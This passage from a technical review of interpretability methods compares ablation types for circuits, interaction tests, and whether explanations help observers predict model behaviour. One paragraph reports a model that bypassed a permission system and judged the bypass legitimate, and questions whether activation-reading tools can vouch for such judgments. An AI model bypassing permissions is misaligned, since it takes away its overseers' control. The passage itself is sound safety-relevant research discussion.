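They concluded that the type of ablation partly defines the task. If everything outside the circuit is set to zero, the circuit must itself contain whatever makes the network output a name at all. If those parts are instead set to their averages over similar sentences, they still supply this, and the circuit only has to pick the right name. On this view, the two scores measure different things and can both be correct. But people usually cite a circuit as the explanation of a behaviour without mentioning the type of ablation, which is a problem if a different circuit would have scored better under another type.

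### Choosing between circuits of the same size

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, measured how often this happens in 14 previously described circuits. Four are in pretrained language models: the indirect-object circuit, one for forming acronyms, one for completing the documentation of a Python function, and one for Greater-Than. In Greater-Than, GPT-2 small should complete a range of years, such as "from 1732 to 17", with a year later than the first. The other ten circuits are in small benchmark models built around a known mechanism.

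The experiment had four steps:

1. For each task, they made up to 180 variants of the circuit by exchanging between one component and three-quarters of them for components outside it. The size stayed the same.
2. They ran each variant on 100 prompts and replaced everything outside it with values from other prompts, with averages or with zeros. The score was the KL divergence, a measure of how far the variant's output probabilities are from the full network's.
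3. On 100 new prompts, they checked how often the variant gave the same answer as the full network or, for Greater-Than, a later year. This test always used resampling.
4. They compared the variants in pairs. A pair is misranked if the variant that did worse on the new prompts had the better score.

These are the shares of misranked pairs in the pretrained models:

| Task | Resampling | Averages | Zeros |
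|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 6.1% | 24.7% | 19.5% |
| Greater-Than | 4.4% | 6.2% | 53.4% |
| Python documentation | 5.6% | 12.7% | 18.6% |
| Acronyms | 7.8% | 20.2% | 33.8% |

On Greater-Than, the score with zeros misranked more pairs than a coin toss would, which is at most half. Variants with half of their connections exchanged gave a later year in only 56% of tests on average, compared with 99.7% for the published circuit, but 26 of 30 such variants scored better than the published circuit with zeros.

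Zeros were not always the worst choice. In comparisons between the published indirect-object circuit and its variants, averages misranked 33.9% of the pairs and zeros only 3.9%. The results also depend on how the output is measured. When Geng and colleagues ranked the variants by logit difference, the misranking rate on the indirect-object task was 2.9% with resampling and 78.7% with zeros, while on Greater-Than it was 9.2% with resampling and 24.6% with zeros. The 53.4% therefore applies to one combination of task, replacement and measure, and a different measure would have made another task look worst. Measures can also agree on the wrong variant, as KL divergence, logit difference and probability difference did in 5,809 of about 150,000 comparisons on the four tasks.

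The comparison also favors the first column, because both its score and the final test use resampling. That score only has to predict the results of the same intervention on new prompts, while the other two have to predict the results of a different intervention. If the final test had used zeros, resampling might have looked unreliable. The table therefore shows that different intervention families rank the same circuits differently, but it doesn't show that resampling ranks them correctly.

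Some separate evidence favours resampling. Exchanging more of a circuit's components should make it worse, and the test with resampling mostly shows this. For the indirect-object task, average agreement with the full network fell from 99% with one connection exchanged to 48% with three-quarters exchanged. The ten small models are a better check because their circuits are known. In those models, a variant with worse answers outscored the known circuit in 3% of comparisons with resampling, 5% with averages and 30% with zeros.

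In practice, researchers choose between circuits that a search program has found, and most of these are better than a circuit with half its connections exchanged. Geng and colleagues ran four such programs 30 times on each task. In the pretrained models, the score misranked 18% of pairs of the resulting circuits with resampling, 28% with averages and 41% with zeros. The loss from choosing the worse circuit was usually small. With resampling, the median was 0.67 percentage points, or two of the 300 test runs (100 prompts with three sources of replacement values each). The loss was five points or more in only 36 of the 959 misranked pairs with resampling, compared with 506 of 2,192 with zeros.

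Many of the misrankings under resampling are therefore near-ties, and a different sample of prompts might have reversed some of them. The large losses under zeros are harder to attribute to chance.

### Context distortion

Geng and colleagues think the cause is that replacing the signals outside a circuit also changes the inputs of the components inside it. They call this context distortion. Those components still do their usual calculations, but on inputs that may be unlike any they receive in the intact network.

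This can reverse a ranking. Suppose, for example, that one part of a network outputs +1 when the right answer is "yes" and −1 when it is "no", and another part outputs 10 on every input. The last step adds the two outputs and subtracts 10 to get the logit difference between "yes" and "no". This difference always favours the right answer by 1, which gives that answer a probability of 73%. Circuit A keeps only the first part, and circuit B keeps only the second.

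| Circuit | Same answer as the network, with resampling | Average KL divergence, with zeros |
|---|---|---|
| A (keeps the ±1) | 100% | 4.2 |
| B (keeps the 10) | 50% | 0.11 |

Resampling replaces circuit A's missing 10 with the value from another input, which is also 10, so circuit A always gives the same answer as the network. It replaces circuit B's missing value with the +1 or −1 from a random input, so circuit B is right half the time. Setting the missing values to zero instead removes the 10 from circuit A. Its logit difference becomes −9 or −11, and it answers "no" to every input with near certainty. Circuit B has a logit difference of 0 and gives each answer a probability of 50%, which is much closer to the network's 73% and 27%. A researcher who used zeros would choose circuit B, although it has no information about the answer.

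The zeros can be defended, since the network does need the 10 and a circuit with both parts would pass either test. In Miller and colleagues' terms, the zeros test for everything the behaviour requires, including parts that do the same thing on every input. That is reasonable to test for, but the score can be a poor guide to which part distinguishes the answers.

To test whether context distortion causes real misrankings, Geng and colleagues took 100 misranked pairs from the search programs' output. The wrong circuit scored better on both sets of prompts, and the average loss was 3.4 percentage points. They then restored some of the replaced signals to the values the intact network produces on the same prompt, without changing either circuit. For each pair, they tried up to 50 random selections, covering 5% to 80% of the components that receive replaced signals. A selection counted as a success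 if it corrected the ranking on both sets of prompts.

They succeeded with 96 of the 100 pairs, including 49 of the 50 that resampling had misranked. In 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the receiving components was enough, typically a single component with 17 incoming connections. Values from real prompts can therefore also distort a circuit's context when they come from the wrong prompt.

The 96 successes are less impressive than they sound because the search had many chances to succeed. If each selection had only a 10% chance of success, 50 independent attempts would succeed at least once more than 99% of the time. The attempts were not independent, but the experiment has no control to show how often such a search succeeds by luck. Running it on correctly ranked pairs, for example, would have shown whether restoring signals reverses correct rankings just as easily. The restored signals can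 also carry information about the answer, as Geng and colleagues acknowledge, so a circuit may do better because it receives part of the answer. The experiment supports the claim that rankings depend on the signals outside the circuits, but it is weaker evidence that distortion, rather than missing information, made the original rankings wrong.

### Removing a circuit instead of isolating it

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) found much closer agreement between zeros and averages. They studied five language models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters on six tasks: addition, simple logic, indirect objects, questions about the colours of objects, easy science questions, and hard science questions. They removed each task's circuit and measured how far accuracy fell on every task. Across 180 combinations of model, task and removed circuit, the falls with zeros and with averages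 had a correlation of 0.97. For circuits made of single neurons, the correlation was 0.86 or 0.80, depending on how the circuits were found.

Differences between this study and Geng and colleagues' may explain why their results seem to conflict. Li and Subramani ablated only the circuit, so most components still received many of their normal inputs, whereas Geng and colleagues replaced everything outside the circuit, which disturbs the retained components much more. A high correlation is also compatible with many misrankings. If removing some circuits lowers accuracy by 5 points and removing others lowers it by 90, two methods can agree almost perfectly overall and still disagree about which of two circuits with similar effects matters more. Li and Subramani also compared two constant replacements, so we can't infer from their result how well either would predict resampling.

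Their main experiment tested how removing a model's circuit for addition would affect its answers to science questions, an effect people rarely examine when studying circuits. If the circuit describes how the model adds, removing it should harm addition more than removing a circuit for something else would.

Li and Subramani used two kinds of attribution patching to rank components by how much they mattered in each of 1,000 examples. The components were attention heads and MLP blocks, the other main part of a language model's layers, which process each position in the text separately. A task's circuit consisted of the components that ranked in the top 10% in at least half of the examples. Li and Subramani removed the circuit and tested the model on 200 new questions. As a control, they removed the same number of randomly chosen heads and blocks from outside the circuit.

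By the usual standards, most of these circuits did well. Removing them lowered accuracy much more than removing random components did, except on the logic task. They were also consistent across examples, since a task's circuit covered, on average, a large part of what mattered in each one. The median across models and tasks was 89% for one attribution method and 78% for the other.

But the circuits were not specific to their tasks. Removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more, on average, than removing another task's circuit. With the other attribution method, the difference was 5.4 points. Circuits for different tasks shared many components, and removing these usually did the most damage. In Llama 3.2 3B, all six circuits shared 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads. One of these heads attended mostly to the beginning-of-text marker, which has no obvious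 connection to any of the tasks.

Addition was an exception. When Li and Subramani removed only the components that the addition circuit did not share with another task's circuit, accuracy on addition fell by 95%, compared with 25% on the other tasks.

Circuits of single neurons had the opposite problem. They were specific, since removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by 27 to 29 points more than removing another task's circuit. But the neurons that recurred in at least half of the examples made up only about 4% of the neurons that mattered in each example, so the circuit describes only a small part of what happens on a given input. On the indirect-object task, however, removing the neuron circuit did not change accuracy at all.

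Whether a lack of specificity counts against a circuit depends on what researchers claim about it. If they claim only that certain components take part in addition, damage to other tasks doesn't contradict them. Li and Subramani point out that models may generalise well because they reuse the same components for many purposes. But if a circuit consists mostly of shared components, it leads to wrong predictions about what would happen if only the model's ability to add were disabled.

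The choice of attribution method affected which components were in a circuit more than the choice of task did. The two methods' circuits for the same task shared only 23% of their combined components, while one method's circuits for two different tasks shared 56%. Each circuit can pass a removal test because a network may contain many sets of components whose removal harms the behaviour.

### What patching one head at a time cannot detect

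The studies described so far changed what replaces a component's output. An experimenter can also keep the replacement values the same and change how many components receive them. This matters for circuits because researchers usually measure heads one at a time and then describe how the heads work together.

Kadu and colleagues use a picture of two lines to explain the problem. Each experiment is a point, with the upstream head's output a on the horizontal axis and the downstream head's output b on the vertical axis. If the normal outputs are a₀ = 1 and b₀ = 3, and the downstream head calculates b = 2a + 1, then patching only the upstream head moves the point along the line b = 2a + 1. Patching only the downstream head moves it along the vertical line a = 1, so single patches only reach points on these two lines.

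The term (a − a₀)(b − ma − c) from the first section is zero on both lines, so single patches cannot detect it. In this example, the simple formula a + b for the logit difference has a rival, a + b + 0.5(a − 1)(b − 2a − 1):

| Intervention | a | b | Simple formula | Rival formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Patch upstream, let downstream recompute | 3 | 7 | 10 | 10 |
| Patch downstream | 1 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
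| Patch upstream, hold downstream at its normal output | 3 | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| Patch both | 3 | 5 | 8 | 6 |

The formulas differ only in the last two rows. In both, changing the downstream output from 3 to 5 normally raises the logit difference by 6 − 4 = 2. Once the upstream head has changed, the simple formula still gives an increase of 8 − 6 = 2, but the rival gives 6 − 2 = 4. A researcher who measured the downstream head's effect as 2 and reused that number elsewhere in the circuit could be off by a factor of two.

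Kadu and colleagues' four-point contrast measures this change directly. If Y(a, b) is the logit difference with the two outputs set to a and b, the downstream head's effect is Y(a₀, b) − Y(a₀, b₀) when the upstream head is normal and Y(a, b) − Y(a, b₀) when it has changed. Subtracting the first from the second gives

T = Y(a, b) − Y(a, b₀) − Y(a₀, b) + Y(a₀, b₀)

If the two heads' effects simply add up, T is zero. T is 8 − 6 − 6 + 4 = 0 for the simple formula and 6 − 2 − 6 + 4 = 2 for the rival. Single patches supply the last two terms, but the first two need extra runs. The contrast detects an interaction but doesn't identify its form. For instance, adding 0.5(a − 1)(b − 3) to the simple formula would also make T equal to 2.

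Single patches leave a larger share of the formula undetermined as the number of heads grows. Suppose the formula can have terms up to the third degree. With two heads, it has ten coefficients. Varying one head while the other stays fixed traces a straight line. Along that line the formula is a cubic in one variable, which four measurements determine. The two heads' lines share one point, so single patches provide 4 + 4 − 1 = 7 independent constraints and leave 30% of the degrees of freedom open. With five heads, there are 56 coefficients and 5 × 4 − 4 = 16 constraints, which leaves 71% open.

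These results assume that the downstream head's output is a straight-line function of the upstream head's. Kadu and colleagues proved that only terms of the fifth degree or higher can stay hidden if the connection is a normalisation step, which rescales activations, and that no terms can if it is a softmax, the function that sets attention weights.

Connections in trained networks are not exactly linear, so the recomputed values scatter around the line and provide a little information about the space beside it. In 185 runs on pairs of attention layers in GPT-2 small and two larger Qwen models, a cubic term always had some effect under single patches. But in 171 of these runs, the term's mean square was more than ten times larger under joint patches than under single ones. So single patches can in principle expose the rival formula, but only through a small difference.

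A comparison between families of interventions can also mislead if one family covers a wider range of values. Kadu and colleagues' single patches went beyond the values that real prompts produce, while their first joint patches did not. In 105 of the 185 runs, the joint patches seemed to constrain some formula less well than the single patches did. When both families used the same range of strengths, this happened in only nine runs. Without this correction, Kadu and colleagues would have mistaken an effect of strength for an effect of the type of intervention.

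### Joint patches on the indirect-object circuit

Kadu and colleagues measured the four-point contrast for the S-Inhibition heads and the Name Movers in GPT-2 small. They paired each of four S-Inhibition heads with each of three Name Movers and tried 256 joint changes for each pair and prompt. The 2.62% departure cited at the start of this reference is the median over 31 such runs. It is the typical size of T, about 0.007 logits, relative to the Name Mover's usual effect of about a third of a logit. Single changes could depart further, and the largest departure in a run was typically 17% of the usual effect.

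A measurement from a single patch therefore carries over well for these heads. But the experiment forces the Name Mover's output to a chosen value, so it does not test the main claim about the circuit, that S-Inhibition heads change where the Name Movers attend and therefore what they output. It tests only how the two outputs combine afterwards, so two unrelated heads could also pass.

Kadu and colleagues repeated the experiment on 24 new prompts, with criteria set before the repeat. The contrast was below both of their limits in all eight sentence templates, although they had chosen the limits after seeing the first experiment's results. They had also predicted a larger contrast for the circuit's heads than for four controls, which were early heads with no claimed role. That comparison was unresolved because it required at least 90% of the runs in each group to exceed ten times the rounding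 noise, and fewer than half of the control runs did. The typical contrast was about 50 times smaller for the controls, but they are also in much earlier layers, so even a clear difference might have come from depth instead of the heads' roles.

The researchers also tried to predict the joint patches from the single ones. They reduced each head's output to one number, fitted a cubic formula to the single patches, and tested it on joint patches that used new source prompts. They measured accuracy with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the average. The cubic formula scored −439, so its squared errors were 440 times as large as those from predicting the average. A formula without interaction terms, fitted to the same single patches, scored 0.70, higher than the 0.42 scored by a cubic formula fitted to other joint patches.

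The cubic formula has the same fault as the altered version of Galileo's law. Its extra terms had little effect on the single patches, so the fitting procedure could give them almost any size, and they produced large errors elsewhere. The formula's typical error in predicting the four-point contrast was 7.45 logits, compared with 0.010 for predicting no interaction.

Only the joint patches showed that the interactions were far smaller than the cubic formula implied. With the single patches, a standard statistical test on the formula had detected interactions in 26 of the 31 runs on the circuit and in none of the 28 control runs. But the test assumed that the errors were equally large along both lines, which was false. Under five other assumptions, it also detected interactions in 8 to 16 of the control runs.

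The simpler formula was also incomplete. Its R² of 0.70 leaves 30% of the variation unexplained, even though the measured effects add up almost exactly. This is probably because one number per head discards most of what the head outputs. In this case, a rough explanation with fewer terms held up under a new kind of intervention, while a more flexible one from the same data failed.

### Whether circuits transfer between families

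Kadu and colleagues also expected circuits to transfer badly, and they registered this prediction before testing it. They found one circuit with each of two intervention families and scored both circuits with both families. They predicted that each circuit would reach a faithfulness of at least 0.85 with its own family and lose at least 0.25 with the other. The prediction failed, and the two circuits shared most of their components.

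This result doesn't establish that circuits transfer well, because a large loss in only one direction would also have counted as a failure. In Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, for instance, attribution patching did much worse when it searched with averages than when it searched with values from other prompts, which the benchmark uses for testing.

The failed prediction is also consistent with the misrankings that Geng and colleagues found. For example, one circuit might have a faithfulness of 0.92 with one family of interventions and 0.88 with another, while a second circuit has 0.90 and 0.91. Neither loses anywhere near 0.25, but their order reverses. A researcher who wants a circuit that works tolerably well under both families could choose either, but which one ranks as the better explanation depends on the family used.

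Kadu and colleagues suggest that their prediction failed because a circuit is only a set of components. The simple formula and its rival involve the same two heads but combine their effects differently. A list of heads can therefore stay the same from one family to the next while a formula based on it fails, as the cubic one did.

The overlap between their two circuits is also hard to interpret without a comparison. In Li and Subramani's models, circuits for entirely different tasks shared more than half of their combined components when they came from the same attribution method. Two circuits for the same task might also overlap because the method tends to select components that matter for almost everything the model does.

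## What an explanation lets an observer predict

Most of the tests so far compare the output of a circuit or an algorithm with the network's. These comparisons don't show whether a person who has read the explanation can predict anything about the network. To test this, researchers can give an observer the explanation, describe a change to the network or its input, and ask the observer to predict the result.

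Counterfactual simulatability is how much an explanation helps an observer predict a model's output on changed inputs. The idea comes from a 2023 paper by Yanda Chen and colleagues. An observer can often guess the output without any explanation, so the score has to be a difference:

uplift = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

Suppose an observer predicts 80% of outputs correctly after reading an explanation. The explanation is very useful if the same observer gets 50% right without it, but slightly harmful if the observer gets 82% right without it.

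### Predicting the effect of a changed prompt

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong et al., 2026) introduces CHIVE, a program that produces thousands of such questions from ordinary conversations with language models. In one conversation, Google's Gemma-3-27B explains some code containing the function randomNum(max, min), which multiplies a random fraction by its first argument, rounds down and adds its second argument. For example, randomNum(10, 2) returns a number from 2 to 11. Gemma got the range wrong in 26 of 30 responses, for instance by giving it as 2 to 9. When CHIVE renamed the arguments a and b, Gemma got it wrong in only 1 of 30, so the names "max" and "min" had apparently caused the mistake.

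CHIVE collects 30 responses to each prompt and has a language model search them for unexpected behaviour. The language model then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways, measures how often the behaviour occurs after each edit, and writes an explanation. Karvonen and colleagues use the measured effects of the edits as the right answers for their test, without assuming that the explanation is correct.

The observer in this test is another language model. It reads the original conversation and a claim that a certain edit would change the frequency of the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. A claim counts as true if the edit changed the frequency by at least 50 points and as false if it changed it by at most 15. The false claims are usually plausible because they concern edits the investigator had thought worth trying.

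Some observers could also use one of three tools that describe the activations of the model under study. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about activations. A natural-language autoencoder writes a description of an activation. A sparse autoencoder lists the active features, each with a short label. The table gives each observer's AUC, the chance that it rates a random true claim as more probable than a random false one. Guessing would give 0.5.

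| Information available | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any observer's predictions. Most of the differences were tiny, but Gemini did significantly worse with either kind of autoencoder. Giving Opus more tool calls didn't help, and neither did having another model optimise the prompts and settings overnight.

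The observers did take the tools into account. With the natural-language autoencoder, Opus predicted more often that an edit would have no effect. Its accuracy on edits that mattered fell from 73% to 63%, while its accuracy on edits that didn't matter rose from 74% to 81%. In one case, a model had to look up a streamer's goals on Twitch, but the user hadn't named a streamer. The model chose "xqc", which appeared in the prompt only as the default setting of an unrelated tool. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, so Opus predicted that changing the default would make no difference, but changing it eliminated the behaviour.

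The descriptions usually covered both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, which the observer could usually see in the conversation anyway, but they almost never connected the two. Karvonen and colleagues found an explicit statement that one caused the other in only three of 479 claims about edits that did matter. What-if questions are about this connection, so a description of what is active at each word leaves out most of what the observer needs.

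This result is limited because most of the behaviours were simple. The highest achievable AUC is also unknown, since the effects of some edits may be impossible to predict without making them. The same kinds of tools had helped investigators find hidden quirks that researchers had deliberately trained into models. Such a quirk often shows up as a concept that doesn't belong in the conversation, so a tool that lists active concepts can expose it.

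The result still matters for how companies use these tools. Anthropic has reported that a model viewed its own bypass of a permission system as legitimate. Karvonen and colleagues point out in a summary of their work that this is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed the system had it viewed the bypass as illegitimate. They recommend treating such causal claims as only suggestive when they depend on tools that read activations.

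### Weak and strong observers

Karvonen and colleagues also used CHIVE's results to train two of Alibaba's Qwen models, with 8 billion and 397 billion parameters. They trained one copy to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether an edit would change its behaviour, and a separate copy to explain its behaviour and cite edits that supported the explanation.

The yes-or-no training generalized to new situations. Both models came within 0.03 AUC of Opus on investigations held out of training, including some that used conversations from PETRI, an automated safety-testing program that had supplied none of the training data.

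The training also improved the model's predictions about planted hints, which it had not covered. In one test, a user describes a quarrel and adds an opinion about who was wrong. The model gives a verdict, then predicts whether it would have given the same one without the opinion. Before this training, the 8-billion-parameter model always predicted that its verdict would change. Afterward, it predicted a change in 82% of cases where the opinion had mattered and 9% where it hadn't. With hints planted in multiple-choice questions, these figures were 83% and 53%, so it often overestimated the influence of these hints.

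The written explanations were less successful. Karvonen and colleagues gave them to five observers, from the small Gemma-3-12B to Opus 4.8, and compared how well each observer predicted with and without them. Explanations from the untrained models did not improve predictions. Explanations from the trained models improved the weakest observers' predictions but made the strongest observers' predictions worse.

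The trained models' explanations contained confident, specific statements about what various edits would do, and many were wrong. Suppose such statements are right 70% of the time and an observer always believes them. An observer who would get 60% right unaided improves to 70%, while one who would get 80% right drops to 70%. Karvonen and colleagues add that a strong observer can better work out what an explanation implies, so a wrong explanation can mislead it more. Weak observers may also fail to use a good one.

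Uplift therefore depends on the observer as well as the explanation, just as IIA depends on the choice of interventions. It also depends on the task. Karvonen and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Harry Mayne and colleagues in which models' explanations of their own decisions did help observers. The models based those decisions on tables of data, which offer fewer possible causes than a long conversation.

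### Predicting mistakes from internal variables

An algorithm that always gives the right answer can't explain a model's mistakes, but it can help predict them. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) took algorithms from previous research and used distributed alignment search to locate their variables in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They then checked whether the model still computed those variables on unfamiliar prompts. When it didn't, its answer was more likely to be wrong.

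Their main method is counterfactual simulation. For the indirect-object task, the algorithm has a variable that records whether the first or the second name is the answer. The method has three steps:

1. Run the model on a new sentence. Record its answer and the activations that hold the variable.
2. Copy those activations into runs on several older sentences that the model completed correctly.
3. Check whether the model now gives the name in the matching position in each older sentence.

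If the new answer was the second name, for instance, the copied activations should make the model give the second name in the older sentences too. If V is the variable, B is everything else in the activations and Y is the output, the method estimates

P(Y | V) = the average of P(Y | V, B) over the older sentences

A high value means the variable leads to the same kind of answer whatever the rest of the sentence contains. This suggests the model is still using its usual algorithm.

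Value probing, an alternative that takes less computation, trains a simple classifier to predict the variable's value from the model's activations on familiar prompts. If the classifier assigns a 97% probability to the value "second" on a new sentence, the model's answer is probably right. If the probability is only 55%, the variable's value is unclear and the model is more likely to make a mistake.

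Huang and colleagues tried both methods on five tasks and changed the prompts for each in two ways. They compared the results with two common approaches. One uses the model's own confidence in its answer. The other trains a probe on examples of right and wrong answers, usually with activations from the last word of the prompt. These are the AUCs for one of the two changes in each task, with 0.5 again meaning chance:

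| Task and change | Confidence (best version) | Probe at last word | Probe at the variable | Value probing | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price ranges, different currency format | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.693 | 0.777 | 0.856 |
| Indirect object, names from another language | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.806 | 0.611 | 0.997 |
| Recalling facts, different examples in the prompt | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.917 | 0.652 | 0.931 |
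| Multiple-choice exams, distracting text | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.694 | 0.774 | 0.810 |
| Following an instruction, reworded prompt | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.650 | 0.649 | 0.772 |

Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten changes. One exception was a longer prompt in the instruction task, where the model's confidence scored 0.931 and simulation scored 0.860. Value probing was erratic, and on names from another language it was not much better than chance.

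Comparing the two probe columns shows the effect of having an explanation most clearly, because the probes use the same method and differ only in location. On familiar prompts, location made no difference in four of the five tasks. On changed prompts, using the variable's location raised the AUC by between 0.02 and 0.22 for price ranges, names and facts, but made almost no difference for the exams and the instruction task, where researchers know much less about the algorithm. Knowing the variable's location therefore helped most on unfamiliar inputs, at least when the algorithm was well understood.

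Counterfactual simulation needs the answer the model has already given, so it isn't strictly a forecast. It estimates whether that answer is right but doesn't predict which wrong answer a model will give. Value probing can work before the model answers, but its scores are lower.

Huang and colleagues also found that locations with a higher IIA generally had a higher AUC, but the relationship disappeared as IIA approached 1. Some early layers had a high IIA but were poor predictors of whether the answer would be right. The model probably computes these early variables correctly even when it makes a mistake later. A variable can therefore control the output as an algorithm implies and still be of little use for predicting mistakes.

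### Predicting the effects of internal changes

An observer can also try to predict the results of interventions inside the network. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained language models to do this for activation patching. A typical question is whether copying the activations for one word from "Rome is the capital of" into "Paris is the capital of" changes the answer from "France" to "Italy".

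The predictor receives the sentence, the position of the word, the group of layers involved, and the copied activations averaged over those layers. It has to predict whether the answer will change and what the new answer will be. Li and colleagues balanced the examples so that about half the patches changed the answer at each position and in each group of layers. A predictor therefore can't do well just by learning which locations usually matter.

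They trained two predictors for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-8B. One was a copy of Qwen itself, and the other was Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows the percentage of completely correct predictions for patching and for a second task, which asks how removing a hint would change the answer to a multiple-choice question:

| Predictor | Activation patching | Removing a hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, trained | 64.0 | 83.4 |
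| Llama, trained | 54.1 | 58.1 |
| Qwen, untrained | 5.0 | 8.9 |

Li and colleagues conclude that a model has privileged access to its own workings, meaning that it can use information about itself that another model can't. Part of this advantage may be that a model's activations are already compatible with it. In a related task, the researchers trained models to describe the features of Llama 3.1 8B, which scored 76.2 on its own features. The much larger Llama 3.1 70B scored 63.9 when it had to learn to translate the smaller model's activations from scratch, and 74.1 when the researchers had trained the translation beforehand.

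Karvonen and colleagues looked for the same advantage with the same pair of models and found none. When they trained Llama on data about Qwen, it predicted Qwen's reactions to prompt edits as well as Qwen did. They suggest the advantage may be fragile, or may need more training data to appear on such varied questions.

*Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* studies a simpler system but strictly separates predictions from results. Its artificial network has 24 components with known roles, which the predictor doesn't see. Some components are redundant, so removing either one of a pair does little, but removing both disables a function. Others are complementary and work only together. The predictor learns from the effects of removing each component and up to 56 of the 276 possible pairs. In the final experiment, the program stored its predictions before running any of the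 test interventions.

The average error on unseen pairs fell from 0.034 to 0.015 as the number of training pairs rose from 4 to 56. The error is in units of the removal's effect, which is the mean squared change in the output probability divided by that probability's normal variance. When the researcher shuffled the measured effects among the pairs as a control, the error rose from 0.014 to 0.074, so the predictor must have learned something about particular pairs beyond the usual size of an effect.

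A very simple rule did better overall. It predicts the effect of removing two components by adding their separate effects. These are the average errors from an earlier experiment with 20 networks:

| Predictor | All unseen pairs | Pairs chosen for their interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Add the separate effects | 0.004 | 0.054 |
| Learn from single removals | 0.041 | 0.021 |
| Learn from single and paired removals | 0.027 | 0.028 |

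Most pairs of components hardly interact, so adding their individual effects predicts the effect of removing both nearly correctly. This fails for redundant pairs, where removing either component alone has almost no effect but removing both has a large one. Such pairs are rare, so the failure barely changes the average error over all pairs. But the model trained on pairs had a larger error on interacting pairs than the model trained only on single removals. It correctly identified many redundant pairs but almost no complementary ones.

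### How close a prediction must be

These studies report how good the predictions are on average. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, instead set a limit on the error of each prediction. They call this condition agreement. For an intervention that changes the logit of a word by Δ, the explanation must give a predicted change Δ̂ such that

|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ ξ

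where ξ is the tolerance. The predicted change has to come from the explanation alone, without running the altered model.

Their language model, Steerling-8B, meets this condition by design for one type of intervention. Before it outputs a word, it represents the text as a combination of concepts, and each concept adds a certain amount to the word's logit. Suppose a logit of 3.0 is the sum of 1.8 from "sports", 0.7 from "Italy" and 0.5 from an unlabeled remainder. Removing "sports" at that point must lower the logit by exactly 1.8, so the tolerance can be zero. This doesn't explain how the earlier layers came to represent the text as being about sports.

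For other explanations, the choice of tolerance strongly affects the result. With a tolerance of 0.5, an explanation that always predicts no change would pass on every intervention whose effect is smaller than 0.5. Evaluators therefore also need to compare predictions made with and without the explanation here, because an observer who knows nothing about the network may easily predict within a fixed tolerance.

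Madsen and colleagues also require that the model's training cover the interventions, which excludes many artificial states. This makes the test fairer but limits the what-if questions it can include.

An explanation can meet the agreement condition and still mislead a reader. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept labelled "sports" that also carries information about gender. The calculated effect of removing the concept is correct, but someone who knows only the label wouldn't expect the removal to affect gender. They therefore also require each description to be accurate.

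### Whether circuit graphs would help

The tools that Karvonen and colleagues tested describe activations or features one at a time. A circuit graph also shows how features affect one another, which the tools' descriptions leave out. Karvonen and colleagues mention that predicting the effects of edits may require access to circuits or weights, but they didn't test this.

A circuit graph may not be enough to predict the effect of an intervention. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on how networks store features, explains that circuit graphs are meant to predict the effects of interventions but leave some of the computation unexplained. The graphs often contain error nodes, which stand for whatever the features fail to capture. In one type of graph, the error nodes guarantee that the output exactly matches the original model's on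 the prompt under study, so the match isn't evidence that the graph would predict the effect of a change. In another study that the survey reviews, removing some of the error nodes severely disrupted the model.

Information about connections can also make predictions worse. Kadu and colleagues' cubic formula, which allowed for interactions between heads, predicted joint patches far less accurately than a formula without interactions. On most pairs in the self-intervention study, simple addition predicted better than the models that could learn interactions. A graph might improve predictions for redundant components but worsen others if its connections are inaccurate.

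A direct test would ask the same observer the same questions under three conditions: with the conversation only, with descriptions of the active features, and with those descriptions joined into a graph. The difference in accuracy between the last two would show how much the connections help. The evidence here doesn't settle whether that difference would be positive. The researchers would have to build the graph before making any of the changes, since otherwise it might contain the answers.

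### Forecasts without reasons

The best predictors in this section don't explain much. Li and colleagues' trained model can predict that a patch will change "France" to "Italy", but it doesn't give a reason. Its predictions come from billions of weights, which are as hard to understand as those of the model it describes. The self-intervention study uses a large set of small decision trees, and its author accepts that a predictor can be useful even if people can't understand the terms it uses.

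The hint experiment shows that training on the same investigations can produce reliable forecasts but unreliable explanations. One copy of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen answered only "yes" or "no", and it was usually right about whether the user's opinion had affected its verdict. Another copy, trained to write explanations, cited the opinion as an influence in 84% of cases where it had mattered and 82% of cases where it hadn't.

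The yes-or-no models also had their largest advantage over Opus on behaviours without a clear cause. On claims with a vague proposed mechanism, the smaller model had an AUC of 0.848, compared with 0.822 for Opus. Training had presumably taught the smaller model regularities in its own behaviour that the investigator couldn't put into words.

An accurate forecast is therefore not enough to show that anyone understands the network. Counterfactual simulatability is a better test, because the observer gets only the explanation and has to work out the answer from it. But the explanation could still be little more than a list of results. In the randomNum case, Gemma made the mistake in 87% of responses with the names "max" and "min", 57% with "upper" and "lower", 20% with "range" and "offset", and 3% with "a" and "b". An observer with this list can look up the answer for any of those four pairs.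 The list has no entry for "highest" and "lowest", but an observer who knows that names suggesting limits cause the mistake can still make a prediction about them.

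## Arguments over whether the score measures depth

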